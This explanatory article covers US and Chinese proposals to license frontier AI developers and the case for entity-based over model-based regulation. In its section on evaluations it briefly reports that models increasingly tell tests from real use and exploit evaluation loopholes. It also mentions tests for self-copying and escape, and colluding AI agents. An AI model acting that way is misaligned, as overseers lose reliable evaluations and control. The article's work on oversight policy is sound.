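# Licensing and entity-based regulation of frontier AI developers

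## What licensing and entity-based regulation mean

Licensing and entity-based regulation are two ways for a government to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. Entity-based regulation places legal duties on a company because of what the company is or how much it spends. These duties cover the company's activities as a whole, including how it secures its computers and how it uses its own models before release. A licence is conditional permission that a company must obtain before it begins an activity, and the government can withdraw it. The two approaches often appear together, but either can exist without the other. Governments license products as well as organisations, and a law that applies only to large companies may require no more than an annual report.

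Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

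### How a frontier model comes about

A model of this kind is a very large neural network. It converts an input, such as a typed question, into numbers, performs vast numbers of additions and multiplications, and converts the result back into text. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that people write a learning algorithm, not the rules the model follows. A computer runs the algorithm on training data and discovers by trial and error which operations best serve a goal such as predicting the next word. The numbers this process settles on are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Hadfield notes that engineers can trace an aircraft autopilot's failure to code that a person wrote, but humans cannot currently interpret the software inside an AI model in that way.

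Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators commonly use 10^26 operations as a dividing line. Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops from the summer of 2023, explained that the measure is appealing because more training compute goes with greater ability among models of the same type, and because it is fairly easy to define and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan later disputed both points.

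Developers usually use a new model inside the company before releasing it, if they release it at all. They increasingly use their most capable models to automate their AI research, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outsiders have little oversight of this internal deployment. When releasing a model, most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, while some publish the weights for anyone to download.

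Before releasing a model, and sometimes before using it internally, developers run model evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do to help judge how dangerous it is. The results can change what a company does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

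### Rules for a use, a model or a developer

Use-based regulation applies to a particular application of AI, whoever built the model. For example, HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems that made decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and healthcare. A bank that used AI to sort loan applications would have had to write these documents because the system affected access to loans, regardless of the model's size or cost.

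Model-based regulation applies to a model because of one of its properties, usually its training compute. The best-known American example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, also cost at least $100 million in computing. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

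Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a sample clause for entity-based regulation. It defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A regulator could apply the clause by reading a company's accounts, without examining any model.

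In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. A use-based rule about automated trading would cover the developer along with every other trader. A model-based rule would govern the model if it crossed the threshold. But some of the danger may come from the staff, the trading strategy, or a second, smaller model that works alongside the first and falls below any threshold. An entity-based rule can cover all of these together, which is a large part of why Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer it.

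### The trigger of a law and its substance

Every such law has a trigger, the test that decides whether a developer or model falls under it, and a substance, the things it then requires. People debating AI regulation often confuse the two. A law can have a model as its trigger and still regulate the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, and would then govern matters not directly connected with that model, such as how the company detects employees who might sabotage its systems. The table shows the four combinations of trigger and substance, with duties of the kind that Ball, Ramakrishnan and the drafters of SB 1047 discuss.

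| | Duties about models | Duties about the company |
|---|---|---|
| **A model is the trigger** | A developer must write a safety plan for each model above 10^26 operations | A developer that has trained one such model must screen its staff for insider threats |
| **The company is the trigger** | A developer that spends over $1 billion a year must publish a specification of how each of its public models should behave | The same developer must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

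Only the bottom row has an entity-based trigger, and the bottom right-hand cell is entity-based throughout. The top right-hand cell is a hybrid. Ball and Ramakrishnan call it a sensible intermediate step, though one that keeps the weaknesses of a compute threshold, because someone still has to decide what counts as training compute and a capable model can fall below the threshold.

### What makes a rule a licence

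*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licensing regime as one that authorises people or organisations to do something the law otherwise prohibits. Because the activity is prohibited by default, an official must review and approve the applicant before it begins. This prior permission is the first part of a licence. The second is a set of conditions that the holder must continue to meet. The third is withdrawal, either temporary (suspension) or permanent (revocation). The power to withdraw a licence distinguishes its conditions from ordinary rules backed by penalties.

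Other tools have only some of these parts, or none. Registration requires a developer to identify itself or its model to an agency. In the scheme that Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data went into a model, which tests they had run and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. Under disclosure duties, developers must likewise give information to the public or to officials, but they remain free to proceed. Charnock and colleagues' examples are the periodic private reports under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

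Mandatory standards go further by telling a company how to behave, but the company can start work without permission and faces a penalty only if it breaks them. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the company careful. SB 1047 would have combined these tools without creating a licence. It would have required safety plans and let California's attorney general seek damages when a developer's lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

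A scheme's label does not always show whether it is registration or licensing. Guha and colleagues observe that many registration schemes require government approval, which in effect makes the registrar a licensor. Hadfield's registry also partly resembles licensing. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so an agency could quickly halt the model's deployment by suspending its registration, which she compares to an "off-switch". A developer would not have to pass an examination to enter the market, but it could be removed much as a licence holder could. It therefore helps to classify a bill by what officials may refuse or take away, rather than by the name its drafters chose.

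In 2023, registration seemed much easier to introduce than licensing. Toner and Fist concluded from their workshops that the government could immediately start collecting information about frontier models, but that requiring a licence to train them would be hard to put into practice. Good risk management methods did not yet exist, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy requirements might lead developers to build systems that fell just outside the rules.

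### An airline's certificate and an aircraft's certificate

A licence can apply to an organisation or to a product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on how the government might approve AI models before release, uses the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as one of its templates, but the FAA issues both kinds of approval.

An airline needs an operating certificate. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA grants one when it has investigated the airline itself and found it "equipped and able to operate safely". *Part 119* of the federal regulations forbids a company to fly as an airline without the certificate, or to advertise flights it isn't authorised to operate. The certificate comes with operations specifications, which set the limits and procedures for each kind of flying. The airline must also maintain a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling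 hazards. Another federal regulation requires a large airline to employ a full-time director of safety, a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief inspector and chief pilots, or people in equivalent posts, and to notify the FAA within ten days if any of these posts becomes vacant.

The type certificate concerns the aircraft. To issue one, the FAA must find that the design is sound and that the aircraft "performs properly". The U.S. Code's section on type certificates (2019) directs the FAA to carry out whatever tests it considers necessary for safety, or to make the applicant do so. If the manufacturer later changes the design, the FAA can approve the change through a supplemental certificate. This system suits a product that changes rarely, but AI developers update their models often, and Guha and colleagues point out that an update can alter a model's behaviour and risks.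 A licensing authority would therefore have to decide which updates need a new decision.

The FAA follows the same procedure to suspend or revoke either certificate. It may do so if an investigation shows that safety and the public interest require it. It must tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, hear the holder's answer first. An appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board normally puts the order on hold. In an emergency the order takes effect immediately, but the holder has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the Board must decide within five days of the request.

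The airline certificate has an easily overlooked limitation as a template for AI licensing. It still involves tests, since a new applicant must make proving flights under the rules that would bind it as a certificate holder. More importantly, the FAA also approves aircraft designs, so an official who examines an airline's management can assume that somebody has already examined the design of its aircraft. A licence for AI developers that avoided all judgement of their models would lack that separate check on the technology.

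### Why regulators might not want to depend on model evaluations

Regulators have reason to consider how a developer runs its company as well as test its models, because evaluations may not be dependable. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, since the testers may have prompted it in the wrong way. Models may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Results also go out of date, because a model that receives new tools or more computing time to work out an answer may manage tasks it failed during testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that does better on many tasks the longer it has to think, with no change to its weights.

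Some licence conditions avoid these difficulties because an inspector can check them without running a model, for example by examining a lock, a staff list or board minutes. It is much less clear how an inspector could decide from such checks that a particular model is too dangerous to use. This leaves open how much of a licensing regime for frontier developers, from choosing whom to cover to revoking a licence, could work without testing the models.

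## Licensing proposals from the 2023 Senate framework to the 2026 bills

American proposals to license frontier AI date from the spring of 2023, and Congress has enacted none of them. Many combine permission for a company to operate with permission to sell a particular model. They often don't distinguish between the two, so it is unclear how much the licence would depend on model evaluations.

### The first proposals, May to July 2023

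On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. The agency would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit whether the model complied. "Effort" could mean a company, a project or a model, but whether the licence holder complied would depend largely on the model's test results.

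At the same hearing, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, instead asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and not the underlying technology.

Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed licensing both the developers of highly capable models and the operators of the data centres that run those models. A developer would notify the government before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test it before release, and monitor it afterwards. It could deploy the model only in a licensed data centre. The data-centre licence would depend mainly on the operator's security and controls.

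Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, including Hadfield and Fist, were more cautious in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They argued that a government needs a process for setting safety standards, a registration and reporting system to track what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance, such as voluntary certification, a supervisor with the power to impose penalties, or licensing. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Their suggested standards relied heavily on evaluations of what a model could do and how well its developer could control it.

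They considered licences for deploying a model and for developing one. Before deployment, a regulator can test the finished model, but before training it can examine only the developer's security, plans and record with earlier models. A licence to train is therefore close to a company licence, even if its drafters call it something else.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of September 2023

Altman had addressed a subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. In September 2023 the two senators announced a framework for an AI law, with licensing as its first item. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Blumenthal's office published the text, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces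 it as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The framework has five short sections and contains no compute threshold, deadline or scale of fines.

Companies would have had to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example was GPT-4) or models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. A small firm selling face-matching software to the police could therefore have come under the same regime as OpenAI. The duty to register fell on the company, but whether it applied depended on what the company's models could do or how they were used.

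The senators called for a "licensing regime" and asked companies to "register", but did not explain how registration related to licensing. To hold a licence, a developer would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. It would also have had to register information about its models.

These conditions mixed the licensing of companies with the testing of models. An auditor could check a company's risk management, data governance and incident reporting by interviewing staff and reading records. The testing condition required a company to maintain a testing programme, but the senators set no result that a model had to reach. Read literally, the framework would have let a company release a model that did badly in its tests and keep its licence. The text would equally have let the oversight body refuse the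 licence on the ground that releasing such a model showed poor risk management. The framework does not mention suspending or revoking a licence.

The senators were more specific about the overseer, which would have the power to audit companies seeking licences and cooperate with other enforcers. They also asked Congress to consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. The overseer would monitor technical developments and AI's economic effects, including those on employment. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, to make it harder for the industry to capture the agency or hire away its officials.

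Most of the other four sections could have operated without a licence. They would have let the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies for harms such as breaches of privacy. They would also have specified that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. Developers would have had to disclose information about their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would have kept a public database that included serious incidents. The senators also wanted export controls on advanced models and hardware, and a right to human review for people affected by high-risk automated decisions.

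A response from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) shows how easily licensing AI software can be confused with licensing firms. It quotes the centre's executive director, who told a House committee in June 2023 that a new agency might be needed "to license AI software", but the next sentence is about how to license firms. CSET's main point, which applies to both, is that before the government can license anyone, it has to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wants companies to attend to. CSET offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point.

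Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. The bill he and Hawley introduced two years later did not require companies to hold a licence.

### The bills of 2024 and 2025

Other senators focused on models from the start. IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals, reported that Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell planned a bill to license the deployment of "advanced" models. It also reported that a bipartisan group had written to Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, to propose federal oversight to guard against catastrophic risks.

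Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (U.S. Senate, 2024) on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no real chance of passing. Under the bill, an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed frontier models before deployment. The definition of a frontier model, in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), covers general-purpose models and models designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, if people in the United States can use them.

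The Secretary of Commerce would have recommended any changes to that definition at least every two years, based on models' capability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The government would therefore have needed some evidence of what models could do just to keep the definition up to date.

Blumenthal and Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act followed in September 2025. It would have set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models above a compute threshold. Developers would have had to take part before their models entered interstate or foreign commerce, but the bill set no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could have deployed its model even if the results were alarming. The bill therefore required participation rather than approval, although the headline of Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for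 advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) calls it an approval framework. The department would have used what it learned to draft a plan for permanent oversight and send it to Congress.

The two senators' framework would have required companies to hold licences but left the role of test results unclear. Their bill two years later made the tests compulsory and dropped the licence, along with the conditions on risk management and data governance.

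### The MONITOR Act of December 2026

Congress returned to the subject after what a coalition of advocacy groups described as a summer of incidents involving multiple AI agents. In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for mandatory government safety standards and independent evaluation of models before any internal or external deployment, but not for licences. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

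Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote that same month that developers were losing control of colluding AI agents and that Congress had already failed to regulate social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them at every company. Such monitors would watch the company as a whole.

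The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, focuses on models. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he promises oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the bill "a full-on licensing regime for advanced AI models". A new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish a system of evaluations, and developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The evaluations would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess developers' safety practices, rather than on direct testing by government staff. The government could block dangerous models, and states could keep their own stronger laws.

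Hashim and colleagues describe no provision in the bill that licenses the developer itself. Under a licence that covers only models, a company that fails to get approval for one model can still train the next, and a company with careless security needs no permission to stay in business. A regulator could narrow this gap by making a model's approval depend partly on how its developer is run. But approval would still come at release, after the company had trained the model and possibly used it internally for months. The SAFE AI Act, a rival proposal, would also require tests before internal deployment.

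Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls a de facto licensing regime. The FRONTIER Act, the third major bill before Congress, sets no binding federal safety standards. Its licences would go to the IVOs that assess developers rather than to the developers themselves.

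| Proposal | Who or what needs permission | Who decides | What the applicant must show | Role of model tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Any AI "effort" above a certain scale of capabilities | A new agency | Compliance with safety standards, checked by independent auditors | Largely decisive |
| Microsoft's blueprint, May 2023 | Highly capable models, and the data centres that run them | A government regulator | For a model, risk assessment and expert testing; for a data centre, security and controls | Central for models, minor for data centres |
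| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Possibly the deployment or development of a frontier model | A government regulator | Compliance with safety standards | Central before deployment; before training there is no new model to test |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Companies developing general-purpose or high-risk models | An independent oversight body | Four working programmes, including one for testing, and information about its models | Testing required, no pass mark |
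| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Frontier models, before deployment | An office in the Commerce Department | How it guards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks | The review concerns what the model can do |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | No licence, but advanced models need testing before entering commerce | The Department of Energy runs the programme | That it has taken part | Testing required, no pass mark |
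| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Each advanced model, before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | An evaluation involving an IVO | Central |

Of these entries, only the Blumenthal-Hawley framework clearly makes the company the licence holder for everything it does with AI. Microsoft's data-centre licence also applies to an organisation, but covers only one part of its work.

### Prior permission in China

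China already requires something close to a licence. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This is formally a filing, but in practice officials review the service before launch and can hold it back. It is an example of the registration schemes that Guha and colleagues regard as licensing in effect.

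Model testing plays a large part. Under a technical standard of February 2024, providers were to compile a bank of at least 2,000 questions and show that at least 90% of the sampled answers were acceptable. Many of the forbidden answers concern political content, discrimination or privacy, so a pass is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment.

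### Whether licensing entrenches large companies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in a June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that licences can protect the companies that already hold them. They expected the cost of training a given model to keep falling, so that a government could enforce licensing only through severe controls on computer hardware. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry, which they saw as a safety problem in itself. If most applications ran on a few models, a weakness in one model would expose every application built on it.

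The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small companies. A week after Altman's testimony, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant level of capability without licences or audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending would have a similar effect, since so few companies spend that much. A high threshold protects start-ups that stay small, but it helps less when a challenger is about to cross it. The challenger would have to build a compliance department and wait for a decision while its established rivals already had their licences. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by setting deadlines for its decisions or issuing provisional licences.

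Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for regulation. Microsoft, for example, proposed licensing AI data centres while running some of the largest in the world. But the large developers have not consistently lobbied for strict rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, and describes how far American politics has since turned against such measures. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If he is right, a company can serve its own interests by asking for weak rules as well as by asking for licences. That supports ARI's demand that the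 government, not the industry, write the standards, but it doesn't show that licensing is especially open to capture.

Capture could also happen indirectly, through the IVOs, the private bodies that assess developers. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this risk. It required the head of the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

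### Whether licensing shuts out open models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that licensing would make it very hard for developers to publish their model weights. He wrote that a general-purpose model, like a computer, cannot be guaranteed safe in every possible use, so a regulator that demanded such a guarantee would in effect prohibit open release. The most capable models would then belong to a few companies and governments, whose own staff would still have full access to them. Howard preferred to regulate how models are used and keep their development open.

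Supporters of licensing reply that publishing weights cannot be undone. A regulator can order a developer to switch off a model kept on the developer's own servers, but withdrawing a licence does not remove the copies once thousands of people have copied the weights. A regulator therefore has good reason to examine an open release more closely than a closed one, and its decision depends heavily on tests done before the release.

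Under a company licence, by contrast, a university or a small firm below the spending threshold could publish any model it liked, while a large developer would face the same conditions on security and staffing whether or not it published its weights. Those conditions would offer little protection once the weights were published, because the people running the copies would not be licence holders. Howard's point about insiders is still a reason to regulate companies as well as releases, because a licence that applies only at release doesn't restrict what a developer does with a model it keeps to itself.

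### Whether the government is able to run a licensing system

Guha and colleagues doubted that the government had the technical expertise to license AI, and Toner and Fist's workshops had reached a similar view in 2023. The problem remained in 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reviewed a blueprint for a federal framework and found that its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The institute described the blueprint as a sequence of steps presented as a list of obligations. A government that enacted them all at once would require companies to pass tests that had not yet been developed.

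Ben Lorica, a technology writer wary of new regulation, raised the same difficulty about the narrower idea of requiring developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), he accepted that this seemed practical in principle, but asked who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough for that work.

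Using private assessors would reduce the testing that officials have to do, but it would create other work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists the tasks that the bill would give one new office. The office would grant and oversee the IVOs' licences, define what counts as a substantial change to a model, revise the thresholds for coverage, collect fees, read every confidential report on incidents and catastrophic risks, and advise the Secretary of Commerce on emergency orders. A licensing regime for models would add a decision on each release, which the company would have to wait for.

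Supporters can reply that agencies acquire expertise when they are given a job to do, and that the alternative is voluntary commitments, which ARI describes in its letter as reaching only as far as companies allow. The SAFE AI Act allows some time for agencies to prepare, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. But developers can train and release several more models while an agency becomes competent. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

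Licensing companies would ease the shortage of expertise but not end it. The government already employs people who can audit accounts, inspect a secure building or check that a company has filled a required post, and they could start that work before the science of evaluation matured. But CSET's objection still applies. An inspector judging whether a developer's risk management is good enough needs some idea of which risks matter and how large they are, and much of that knowledge comes from testing models.

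Any of these bills would also need a president willing to sign it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono (2026) expected the new Congress to favour heavy-handed regulation and saw the threat of a veto as a chance to pass something lighter (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). The White House had already warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, according to *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Biometric Update's article on the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

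## The argument for regulating the developer instead of the model

Most American proposals to license frontier AI, including the MONITOR Act, would license individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued against this approach in a July 2025 paper, written before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their argument has four premises. A model's properties are poor targets for a law. Some serious dangers are not properties of any model. A law that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would reward developers for not looking for them. Rules about the uses of AI reach too many people and come too late for dangers that arise in training. Some of these premises support imposing duties on the whole company, but don't show that a property of the company should determine whether those duties apply.

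### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models above that threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

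OpenAI had achieved these gains partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, and partly by giving the models more computing time to think. When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, about 99% of training compute was expected to go into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages used 10 to 20%. Ball had already pointed to an economic problem with these thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Compute costs developers money, so they have a motive to use less of it even without regulation.

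The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models in late 2026 support this part of the argument. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's data. A regulator who ranked the models by pretraining loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

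Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the count includes reinforcement learning. A 10^26 threshold applied model by model would therefore miss most of the models a leading developer released that year. The problem would be smaller under a hybrid law, which covers the whole company once one of its models exceeds the threshold. Anthropic proposes keeping a compute threshold but lowering it to 10^25 operations for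 large developers' models.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, judged training compute the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, on much the same grounds as Toner and Fist. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called compute thresholds the best available tool for keeping the burden of regulation low. The case for thresholds has since narrowed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by Governor Newsom, concluded that training compute should not be used alone and works best as an easily applied first filter for finding developers who may need a closer look.

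Even when a compute threshold serves only as a filter, someone has to count the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, runs that crashed and restarted, and failed experiments. They also ask whether the law should cover a successor trained below the threshold if its developer used a more efficient design discovered by a covered model. They think such questions have too many possible answers. Two states with the same threshold could answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not the other.

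Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a project spends, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. They warn that leaving out repeated and abandoned runs would create loopholes. Their principles cover money as well as compute, and a trigger based on a company's research spending would need similar rules. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also had difficulty deciding what to count when they tried to define the work that makes AI more capable. The simplest robust definition was everything an AI company does. Any narrower definition required judgements about which safety research and product development to leave out.

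Ball and Ramakrishnan also claimed that nobody had devised a better model property to use as a trigger. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Mowshowitz thought it a good candidate for one such measure (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover replied that developers could game it (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026), and Kaplan stressed that it does not account for reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic considers potentially more dangerous, oaoage reports.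 Pachocki proposed commitments by developers, but a statute that used the same measure would have the same weaknesses.

### What counts as a new model

A rule that applies to each new model must define what counts as a new model. Developers often build on existing models by fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose), combining them, or scaffolding them (adding software that lets them use tools and work in steps). A definition that covered every small adjustment would be unworkable, but a narrower one could miss changes that matter, because nobody is sure which technical features produce the serious risks.

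Ball and Ramakrishnan use disclosure to show how regulating the company avoids the problem. The developer would regularly report whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whatever the company called that decision. The table applies both approaches to six months at an imaginary developer.

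| What the developer does | A report for each new model | Regular reports by the company |
|---|---|---|
| January: releases a large new model | Due at release | Due at once if the release is a major decision, and covered in the next regular report |
| March: adds software that lets the model work alone for days | Due only if the law treats an old model with new software as a new model | Due at once if a substantial gain is likely |
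| April: runs hundreds of small models together inside the company | Probably not due, because each model is below the threshold | Due at once if the combination is likely to be much more capable |
| June: adjusts a few weights to correct a minor fault | Due if the definition is strict | No separate report |

The company's report makes the boundary between old and new models legally irrelevant, but someone still has to decide what counts as "major" or "substantial". If the developer kept quiet in March, it could argue that it had expected no major gain, and the regulator would need evidence of the system's capabilities to prove otherwise. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities remain hard to detect and measure. They argue only that a company-based law would avoid the further dispute over where one model ends and another begins. They would treat published specifications of model behaviour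 the same way. The developer could divide up its models as it liked, provided a current specification covered each one it offered to the public.

Some reporting of this kind already happens voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. None of these figures depends on defining what counts as a new model.

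*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, examined in more depth how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Company-level reporting avoids the definition problem, but a regulator would still need the right to see the evidence and staff who could interpret it.

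### Dangers outside the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe three cases that rules on a developer's handling of its models would not address. A foreign government could steal an algorithm from a careless developer and use it to build powerful models of its own. An unvetted employee could sabotage the developer's internal safety systems. The developer could also quietly abolish the committee that guards against such failures.

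Two models might also each pass an evaluation on their own but pose a serious risk together. For example, a developer might have one model that acts with great autonomy but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has the knowledge but can do little with it. Whether the two are ever combined depends on the company's security and its procedures for internal deployment.

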